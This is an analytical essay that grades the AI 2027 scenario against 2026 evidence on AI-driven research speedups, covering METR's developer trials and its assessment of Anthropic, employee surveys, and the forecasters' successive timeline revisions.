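In the scenario, revenue also becomes less informative in 2027, when the forecast matters most. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself that year, and the share of compute for customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027. Sales would show outsiders the effect of older, weaker models while the newest ones sped up research inside the company.

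Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from almost 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 to just under 50% between the second and third. Annualized revenue rose 14% during October, which would mean about fivefold growth if that rate continued for a year. A chip shortage could cause such a slowdown as easily as weaker progress in the models, and revenue figures alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

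## How much AI speeds up AI research

Much of the plot of *AI 2027* follows from its AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's chips and revenue grow at fairly steady rates, but the multiplier rises from under 2 to 50 in nine months. Without that rise, superintelligence would come years later. The multiplier is also the scenario's hardest figure to measure. Estimates of how AI changes the speed of people's work range from a 16% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, and most measure something other than the multiplier.

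### A year of research in a week

The last column of the table shows how long OpenBrain needs to make the algorithmic progress that human researchers would make in a year without AI. This is 12 months divided by the scenario's multiplier.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Multiplier | Time for one year of ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | 8 months |
| End of 2026 | 1.9x | 6 months |
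| January 2027 | 3x | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4x | 3 months |
| Mid-2027 | 10x | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25x | 15 days |
| September 2027 | 50x | 7 days |

AI 2027 estimates that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes 42 months of human work. If the multiplier is 4x from March to May 2027, 10x in June and July, and 25x in August, OpenBrain does 12 months of that work in the first three months and 20 in the next two. It does the remaining 10 months of work in the first 12 days of August, the month when the superhuman AI researcher arrives in the scenario. If the multiplier had stayed at 1.9x, the same work would have taken 22 months and ended in early 2029.

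Almost three quarters of the 42 months of work falls in the last ten weeks. Before 2027 the scenario predicts only a small increase in the speedup, from 1.5x to 1.9x over most of a year, and the available estimates are too imprecise to show whether it has happened.

### Faster coding, faster algorithms, faster progress

People often confuse coding uplift and the research multiplier with a third speedup, the overall pace of AI progress, which also includes growth in computing power. The same help from AI speeds up coding the most, research less, and overall progress the least.

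If coding takes up a share c of the time in a research project and AI makes coding u times as fast, then:

research speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ u)

The rest of the project's time goes mostly to waiting for experiments to run. Growth in computing power, about half of ordinary progress by the authors' estimate, continues at its normal rate, so:

overall pace = (multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

The table assumes, for illustration, that coding takes half of a project's time.

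| Coding uplift | Multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.17x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 12x | 1.85x | 1.42x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 1.5x |

With these assumptions, doubling the speed of coding makes AI improve only 17% faster, and even instant coding can't double the overall pace, because the chips that run the experiments limit progress.

The formula may be too pessimistic, because researchers can change how they work once coding is faster. They can save chip time by looking for bugs before an experiment starts, making the code more efficient, or getting an answer from several small experiments instead of one large one. But the formula also assumes that chips are available as soon as the code is ready. If a company's chips are already constantly busy, faster coding makes the queue of experiments longer, and the company gains only if those experiments get better.

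### Trials with software developers

The most careful measurements concern coding. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, a coding uplift of 0.84x. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

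The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on developers working in code they had known for years, who had the least to gain from help. Its result doesn't carry over to later models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is of more lasting interest. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast as they would have without it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

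METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which it thought was an underestimate. As AI Futures Project explains, developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, since they would have to do some of their work without it. Suppose that half of developers work 1.1 times as fast with AI and the other half three times as fast. If everyone took part, the study would find that the same total work gets done about 1.6 times as fast. If the faster half stayed away, it would find 1.1x.

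This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because more people refuse to work without them. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound, and in August 2026 his own median for coding uplift was 2x. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new developer data under its work on assessing AI R&D acceleration, but the data cover only coding, and only outside AI companies.

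### What Anthropic's staff report

Evidence from inside an AI company comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic asked its employees how much faster they work with AI.

| Model | When | Reported speedup | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1.25x | Median, among the heaviest users of Claude Code |
| A later Claude model | – | 2x | Median, among heavy users (the mean was over 3x) |
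| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 4x | Geometric mean |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A few months before October 2026 | About 6x | Average |
| Best internal model | October 2026 | About 12x | Average, partly from informal Slack polls |

The values for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview come from AI Futures Project. On LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* quotes the 2x median from an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the October figure and reports that it was double the figure for Mythos 5.

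The rows are hard to compare because they use different statistics. If two people answer 2x and 8x, their mean is 5x and their geometric mean is 4x, and a few very high answers can raise either one far above the median. Individual answers also vary widely. A reader of AI Futures Project's first grading pointed out that answers in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% speedup.

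wunan did not believe the 2x figure, because METR's trial had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's employees overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5, their reported 4x would really be 2.7x, and their 12x would be 8x. An error of that size would leave most of the reported speedup in place. Nobody knows whether the factor is the same for them, though, and it could easily be larger among people who build the product.

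Kokotajlo accepts that employees are probably biased toward high estimates, but he argues that the rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months is still informative unless their bias grew a lot in that time. This is reasonable, but one figure is a median from selected heavy users and the other is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from the change of method.

METR (2026) criticized one of these surveys in its May review of an Anthropic risk report, which had relied on the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but mostly because of other evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also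 called the Slack polls behind the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### The worst score in the first grading

In the first grading, the speedup of AI research progressed at 17% of the scenario's pace, the lowest figure in the grading, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting value. One of them explained in a comment under the AI Futures Project grading that METR's trial had not yet come out when they wrote *AI 2027*. By their revised estimate, the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

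A lower start can produce such a bad grade by itself. In an invented example, the scenario's multiplier starts at 1.20x in April 2025, the real one starts at 1.05x, and both gain 0.02 every month. After nine months, the real multiplier is 1.23x, a level the scenario's multiplier reached after a month and a half. The pace is therefore 1.5 ÷ 9, or 17%, even though the two multipliers have grown equally fast.

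In this example the real multiplier is always seven and a half months behind the scenario. That fixed delay becomes a smaller fraction of the elapsed time as months pass, so the grade would improve even if nothing changed. After 20 months the real multiplier would be 1.45x, which the scenario reached after 12.5 months, for a pace of 63%. Using the 17% pace to stretch the rest of the calendar would therefore make the later dates far too late.

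The 17% figure also caused confusion. The AI blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important component of the forecast and wrote that it was "only 17% of what they'd predicted". Lifland replied that the 17% referred to the pace of progress, not the amount of uplift. He then made his own mistake by describing the pace as "17% slower than we predicted", which would mean 83% of the predicted pace.

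The writer corrected the post, but his larger point still holds. The forecast had been wrong about the quantity its takeoff depends on, and the error made the takeoff look closer.

### METR at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that did not rely on asking people how productive they felt. Four METR researchers, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and the company's spending on its own AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring how much AI speeds up research worked closely with them. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models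 About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

METR's estimate of a doubling (possibly as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x) applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It refers to the overall pace, so it covers everything that makes the models better, including more chips and staff.

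Anthropic measures its models' capabilities with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026) reported that the models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

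METR then tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the 11 weeks.

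If METR is right, AI has sped up Anthropic's research more than faster coding alone could under the assumptions in the illustrative table above. An increase of 0.9 in the overall pace, 80% of it due to AI, gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7x. In the table, even unlimited coding speed gives only 1.5x. Either experiments hold research back less than the table assumes, or AI is also helping Anthropic's researchers choose better experiments and get more out of each chip.

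### How firm the estimate is

METR's confidence interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its methods, such as how it estimated the difficulty of the benchmarks, the result ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4x. This kind of index infers each benchmark's difficulty from which models do well on it, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's models. METR offered two explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the figure from Anthropic's models alone the better guide. METR did not settle on either explanation.

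The estimate also relies on a few unreleased models. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer internal models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, so they fall at the end of the trend line, where points strongly affect the slope.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule out this reading. A one-time gain of 14 points would raise a year's progress from 15 points to 29, just as a lasting speedup could, but the following year would bring 15 again. In August, AI Futures Project still set its model to growth of 15 points a year on Epoch's index, which relies on public scores.

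METR gave reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The acceleration may be smaller than estimated if METR underrated causes other than AI, if AECI gives too much weight to tasks a computer can check, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be larger if the most recent growth is faster still, or if AECI has sometimes understated the models' real-world effect. The concern about checkable tasks is related to Naam's finding that AI does much worse on companies' real research tasks than on METR's. A doubling on well-specified tasks could accompany a much smaller change in the rest of research.

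Outsiders can do little to resolve these doubts. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages. The removed material includes the evidence on training compute, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

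Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would cover how Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

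Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who says the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who found the results alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic, since its access depends on the company's cooperation. Their concern has some merit, but METR did publish conclusions that contradicted Anthropic's public account.

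In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speedup of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

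Few forecasters had expected such a large speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Mowshowitz found people's surprise more striking than the speedup itself. Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5x in a system card six weeks earlier, so he thought anyone who changed their forecast sharply in November had been ignoring what the companies were saying.

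### Is reality five months ahead of AI 2027?

Lifland and colleagues based their claim of a five-month lead on an AI-driven pace of 1.7x, which they calculated from METR's estimate. The claim contributed to their new forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It is possible to test it against the multipliers in *AI 2027*, but METR measured the overall pace, so the estimate first has to become a multiplier. Reversing the earlier formula gives:

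multiplier = 2 × overall pace − 1

An AI-driven pace of 1.72x corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4x. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier is 1.9x at the end of December 2026 and 3x in January 2027, so it passes 2.4x around New Year. METR's estimate is for October 2026, so on this calculation reality was two to three months ahead of the scenario.

The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures. The assumptions are that AI caused 80% of the increase in every row, that AI had no effect in the earlier period, and that the scenario's multiplier changes evenly between its published values.

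| METR's figure for the overall pace | Part due to AI | Multiplier | Scenario reaches it | Compared with October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end) | 1.24x | 1.5x | Early 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.32x | 1.6x | June 2026 | About 4 months behind |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 2.4x | New Year 2027 | 2 to 3 months ahead |
| 3x (high end) | 2.6x | 4.2x | March 2027 | About 5 months ahead |

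Changing the assumptions behind the main estimate can make the gap five months. If growth in computing power supplied three quarters of ordinary progress instead of half, algorithmic progress would have to speed up much more to have the same overall effect. The multiplier would then be 3.9x, which the scenario reaches in March 2027. The gap would also be five months if the 1.7x pace described August 2026 instead of October.

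Correcting for AI's help in the earlier period barely changes the date. If the multiplier had already averaged 1.2x between March 2024 and October 2025, the current multiplier would be about 2.8x, which the scenario also reaches in January. The scenario's multiplier rises so sharply at New Year that any value between 1.9x and 3x gives nearly the same date.

Confusing the two kinds of speedup makes a larger difference. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 1.7x around July 2026, so someone who compared the 1.7x pace directly with the scenario's multipliers would conclude that reality was three months behind.

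The claim of a lead therefore holds if METR's main estimate is right, but five months is toward the high end of what the scenario's published numbers support. The estimate that includes all developers shows a delay instead. Mowshowitz also thinks AI progress is accelerating, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The scenario's next values are much easier to tell apart. Its multipliers of 3x in January 2027, 4x in March and 10x in mid-2027 correspond to overall paces of 2x, 2.5x and 5.5x, or 30, 38 and 83 AECI points a year, given Anthropic's old rate of 15. Growth of 83 points a year would be visible within a few months, whatever method METR used to measure it, if Anthropic let someone see the scores of its unreleased models.

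## How the authors revised their timelines, 2025 to 2026

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates for automated coding later, then moved them earlier in April and August 2026. In November 2026 they forecast that a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. Some of these revisions followed new evidence about AI, while others came mostly from changes to their forecasting models.

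### Medians for different milestones

The authors' forecasts were not all for the same milestone. In the table, SC stands for superhuman coder, AC for Automated Coder, and SAR for superhuman AI researcher. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
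| April 2025 | 2028 (explosive speedup of AI research) | 2030 (SC), about 2031 (broadly superhuman AI) |
| November 2025 | Somewhat later than 2027 | Somewhat later than 2027 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (AC) | Early 2032 (AC) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC), about the end of 2028 (SAR) | January 2030 (AC), about 2030 (SAR) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

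The entries for November 2025 come from the authors' note on the scenario's site. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's earlier median for SAR in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from about the end of 2028 into 2027, and Lifland's moved by about three years. Kokotajlo's last two rows both contain the year 2027, but the date in August was for AC.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters nearly agreed on how soon AC could arrive but differed by decades on how late it could be. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it 10% by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029 and gave it 90% by January 2050.

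### December 2025: lower speedups

On 31 December 2025 the project released the AI Futures Model, a single simulation of both timelines and takeoff. The model starts from forecasts of how fast the leading company's chips and research staff will grow. It measures AI's capability by effective compute, which determines the share of coding tasks AI can do. The model adds this work to the human engineers' work and calculates how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. After AC, most of the further speedup comes from AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

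The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimates of early research speedups. The speedup applies to all the research still to be done, so lower estimates mean a later date. Research that would take six years without AI would take three with an average speedup of 2x, but five with 1.2x.

The authors had some new evidence for the lower estimates. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed software developers down, came out after *AI 2027*. But the trial covered only coding with early-2025 tools, and the authors had to assume speedups for years of later AI systems. The December revision was therefore mainly a change to the model. In a comment on the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo told a reader that he was eager for good real-world data on these early speedups to compare with the model's predictions.

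He also corrected the reader's summary, which said the date had shifted from 2027 to 2031. He wrote that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029", because he and Lifland preferred different settings. Lifland's median moved by roughly two years, from 2030 for SC to early 2032 for AC. It moved less than the model's output because he had never fully trusted the old model. That model gave December 2028 for SC, and he had added more than a year to allow for mistakes he could not identify.

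*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centers and chips. Those shortages matter to any forecast of computing power, but the authors emphasized the lower speedups.

Measurements available in 2025 also supported later dates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, or 8.6 doublings. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, 8.6 doublings take 25 months, which moves the date from August 2029 to September 2027.

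### April 2026: faster time horizons

In April Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo listed these reasons:

| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| METR's revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had a faster trend | New measurement, partly of old models |
| Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend | New evidence |
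| The authors shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Model setting, based on the two rows above and a reanalysis of older data |
| Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC requires from three years to one | Judgment, after Opus 4.6 impressed him |
| Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release | New evidence |
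| Events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which implied AC in 2028 | New evidence |
| Researchers at AI companies still expected automated research soon | Expert opinion |

A rough calculation shows the effect of each of the two changes to Kokotajlo's settings. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and grows exponentially. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves another six months. On these assumptions, the faster doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction, and that setting is based mostly on data. The lower requirement is much harder to check, because nobody has observed an Automated Coder and measured its time horizon.

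The authors gave the opinions of company researchers only a little weight, since many other researchers expected later dates. But Kokotajlo argued that these opinions were still some evidence, because if nobody at the AI companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

The medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between AC and TED-AI changed little. The authors now expected AI to automate coding sooner, with other work following about as quickly as they had previously forecast.

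### August 2026: three ways to date Automated Coder

Until August, the AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute AC requires. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that this method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which time horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed about how much the growth of time horizons would accelerate.

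That disagreement can change the forecast by decades. METR noted in February that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The reference site Longterm Wiki reproduces a note that appears to describe this version. In it, the researcher calls the full model "extremely sensitive to time horizon in a way I wouldn’t endorse". Changing the setting for how quickly doublings get easier could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The researcher suspects that rough estimates of coding uplift would narrow the range much more.

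In August the authors added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, making three methods, which they call anchors. Each anchor sets the effective compute at which AC arrives, and the same simulation then calculates when the leading company reaches that level. Each author weights the anchors, giving the most weight to uplift.

A simpler calculation needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the authors subtract one and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If U is today's uplift, A the uplift at AC and D the doubling time in months, then:

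months until AC = D × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over one. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months until AC | AC arrives |
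|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.7x | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| AC requires an uplift of 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The definition of AC matters least here. Raising the required uplift from 10x to 32x adds only nine months. The present uplift matters much more if it is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x, because the calculation then starts from almost no uplift. He settled on 2x after also considering Anthropic's survey result of 4x and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for research labor as a whole.

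Kokotajlo started his doubling-time estimate from the rise from 1.25x to 4x over seven months in Anthropic's surveys. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt growth was slower. This moved the simple date by six months.

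For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI later asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question is very close to the definition of AC, at which a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep its coding agents. A researcher who considers 40% an even trade thinks that 60% of the team with the agents does as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of about 1.7x if output is proportional to headcount. The answers are subjective estimates for research teams, and the researchers may have assumed that weaker agents would remain available. The implied uplift is still much closer to Kokotajlo's 2x than to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported the same month.

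The full model gave Kokotajlo a date of about December 2027, earlier than the simple calculation did. In that model, the doubling time shortens as AI automates more coding tasks, and AI's contribution to research also makes effective compute grow faster. He moved the date one month earlier because of the scenario's 75% pace and published a median of November 2027.

The authors guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached AC. They fitted past revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold growth, because they expected a slowdown. At sixfold growth, doubling the guessed revenue delays the predicted arrival of AC by less than five months.

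The August revision mostly changed the method, and some of the changes slowed the forecast. The old code had treated recent AI progress as if humans had produced it alone, so it overestimated how much AI would speed up future progress. The authors corrected this. They also began to simulate the training run needed to turn a better algorithm into a better model, which slowed the predicted takeoff.

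Lifland and Halstead both placed their forecasts later than the model's. Lifland allowed for modeling mistakes and a possible shortage of good training data. Halstead thought unreliable judgment or poor alignment might limit coding agents even as their technical skill improved. He lowered the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. But he also saw a reason to expect AC sooner in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, where Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

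### How independent are the three anchors?

Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for each anchor without working out the results in his head, so he took the agreement between the three dates as some reason for more confidence.

The three anchors share a simulation and forecasts of chips and staff, though, so an error in any of these moves all three dates together. Uplift and time horizons both concern coding, and the revenue method depends on an index of benchmark scores. The same people also chose the settings, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

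Such agreement counts for less when the estimates are correlated. If three equally uncertain estimates each have a correlation of ρ with the others, they are worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.7, a guess for illustration, that is only 1.25.

The time-horizon anchor adds little confirmation for another reason. If reasonable settings can produce any date from 2028 to 2049, it is easy to find some that match the other two anchors. Kokotajlo said he had not looked for a match, but his time-horizon settings already reflected his general sense of how close AC was. In April, for example, he had lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

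### November 2026: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

METR's report on Anthropic provided the real-world check on speedups that Kokotajlo had wanted in December. Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven pace of 1.7x from the report. They reported that in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given that pace less than a 4% chance.

METR's estimate contradicted the low speedups that had been a main reason for the December model's later dates. All three anchors missed the same development because none of them changed how the model turned AI assistance into faster research. The authors examined several explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

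They now thought it likely that SAR would arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. An AI that matched top experts at virtually everything could presumably also do AI research, so the most confident author must have given SAR at least about 65% by the same date. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. The authors also tried several ways of extrapolating to SAR:

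| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Speedups reported by employees keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more research speedup than the one before | July or December 2027 |
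| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its settings, and those in the fourth row depend on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. The first three methods leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. Employees probably exaggerate in their reports, yet extrapolating from those reports gives the latest date.

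All these dates fall within about a year and a half, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, which produced much of it itself. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, several methods would be wrong together.

The last row needs the most caution. The authors ran their existing model and discarded every simulation that did not reach METR's speedup by November. Out of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have a speedup of at least 1.7x. A result this improbable can mean that something unlikely but possible under the model happened, or that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match METR's number for the wrong reasons, and their dates for SAR are unreliable. When the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2x in May, the SAR dates moved later, because the speedup had grown more slowly by then than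 in most of the simulations.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent. They said their modeling might contain errors but doubted that these would change the main conclusions. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, calls METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion. For that to happen, AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to sustain the acceleration without more chips, and Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if it does. The authors' lower confidence in TED-AI than in SAR for 2027 fits this distinction.

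### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August the authors also made their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but AI Futures Project admitted that the authors had not thought much about this and that some had assumed no such delays. The dates before August therefore do not all rest on the same assumption, and Lifland's or Kokotajlo's median could in principle have changed between updates without any change in his view of the technology.

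The new condition separates a forecast about technology from one about politics, but makes grading harder. If SAR arrives in 2027, the November forecast is correct whether or not anyone tried to slow it down. If SAR does not arrive and there was no slowdown, the forecast was wrong, or at least the probability looks too high. If there was a substantial slowdown and SAR does not arrive, the forecast has no clear result.

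A pause would also make the forecast harder to grade. If companies stopped training for three months and SAR arrived in February 2028, subtracting the pause would give November 2027 and make the forecast look right. But companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the pause, so the real delay might be much shorter than three months.

In November the authors assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to satisfy than going as fast as technically feasible. No company literally meets that stricter condition, since all of them use chips and staff for other purposes. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved to that work. A grader could count this as a small deliberate slowdown or as an ordinary part of developing AI.

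Larger steps may follow. In *AI #197*, from December, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing AI development and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI had proposed tracking how well its base models predict text as a way to monitor and pace progress. These measures may not amount to a substantial slowdown, but the authors could avoid a later dispute by defining now what would count as one. They have a particular reason to do so because they are campaigning for a pause that would leave their forecast untested.

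### Updating well or overreacting

The subtitle of the April update was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" An unbiased forecaster should expect to revise in both directions, because anyone who can predict that the next revision will be toward earlier dates should make that revision at once. But a forecaster who overreacts to new evidence also revises in both directions, so the pattern alone cannot show good judgment.

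Lifland's median for automated coding went from 2030 to early 2032, then to mid-2030 and finally to January 2030. These revisions add up to about four years, but the last date is almost the same as the first, although the two are not strictly comparable because SC is somewhat harder to reach than AC. A new model caused most of the shift to later dates, and faster progress on benchmarks caused much of the shift back. Both shifts were defensible on the evidence available, but the December model moved the authors' dates a long way because of an assumption about speedups that they could hardly test.

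Mowshowitz worried about overreaction but thought the November revision went in the right direction. His main complaint was that it came months late, because he thought forecasters should already have believed the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that he had needed only minor changes himself.

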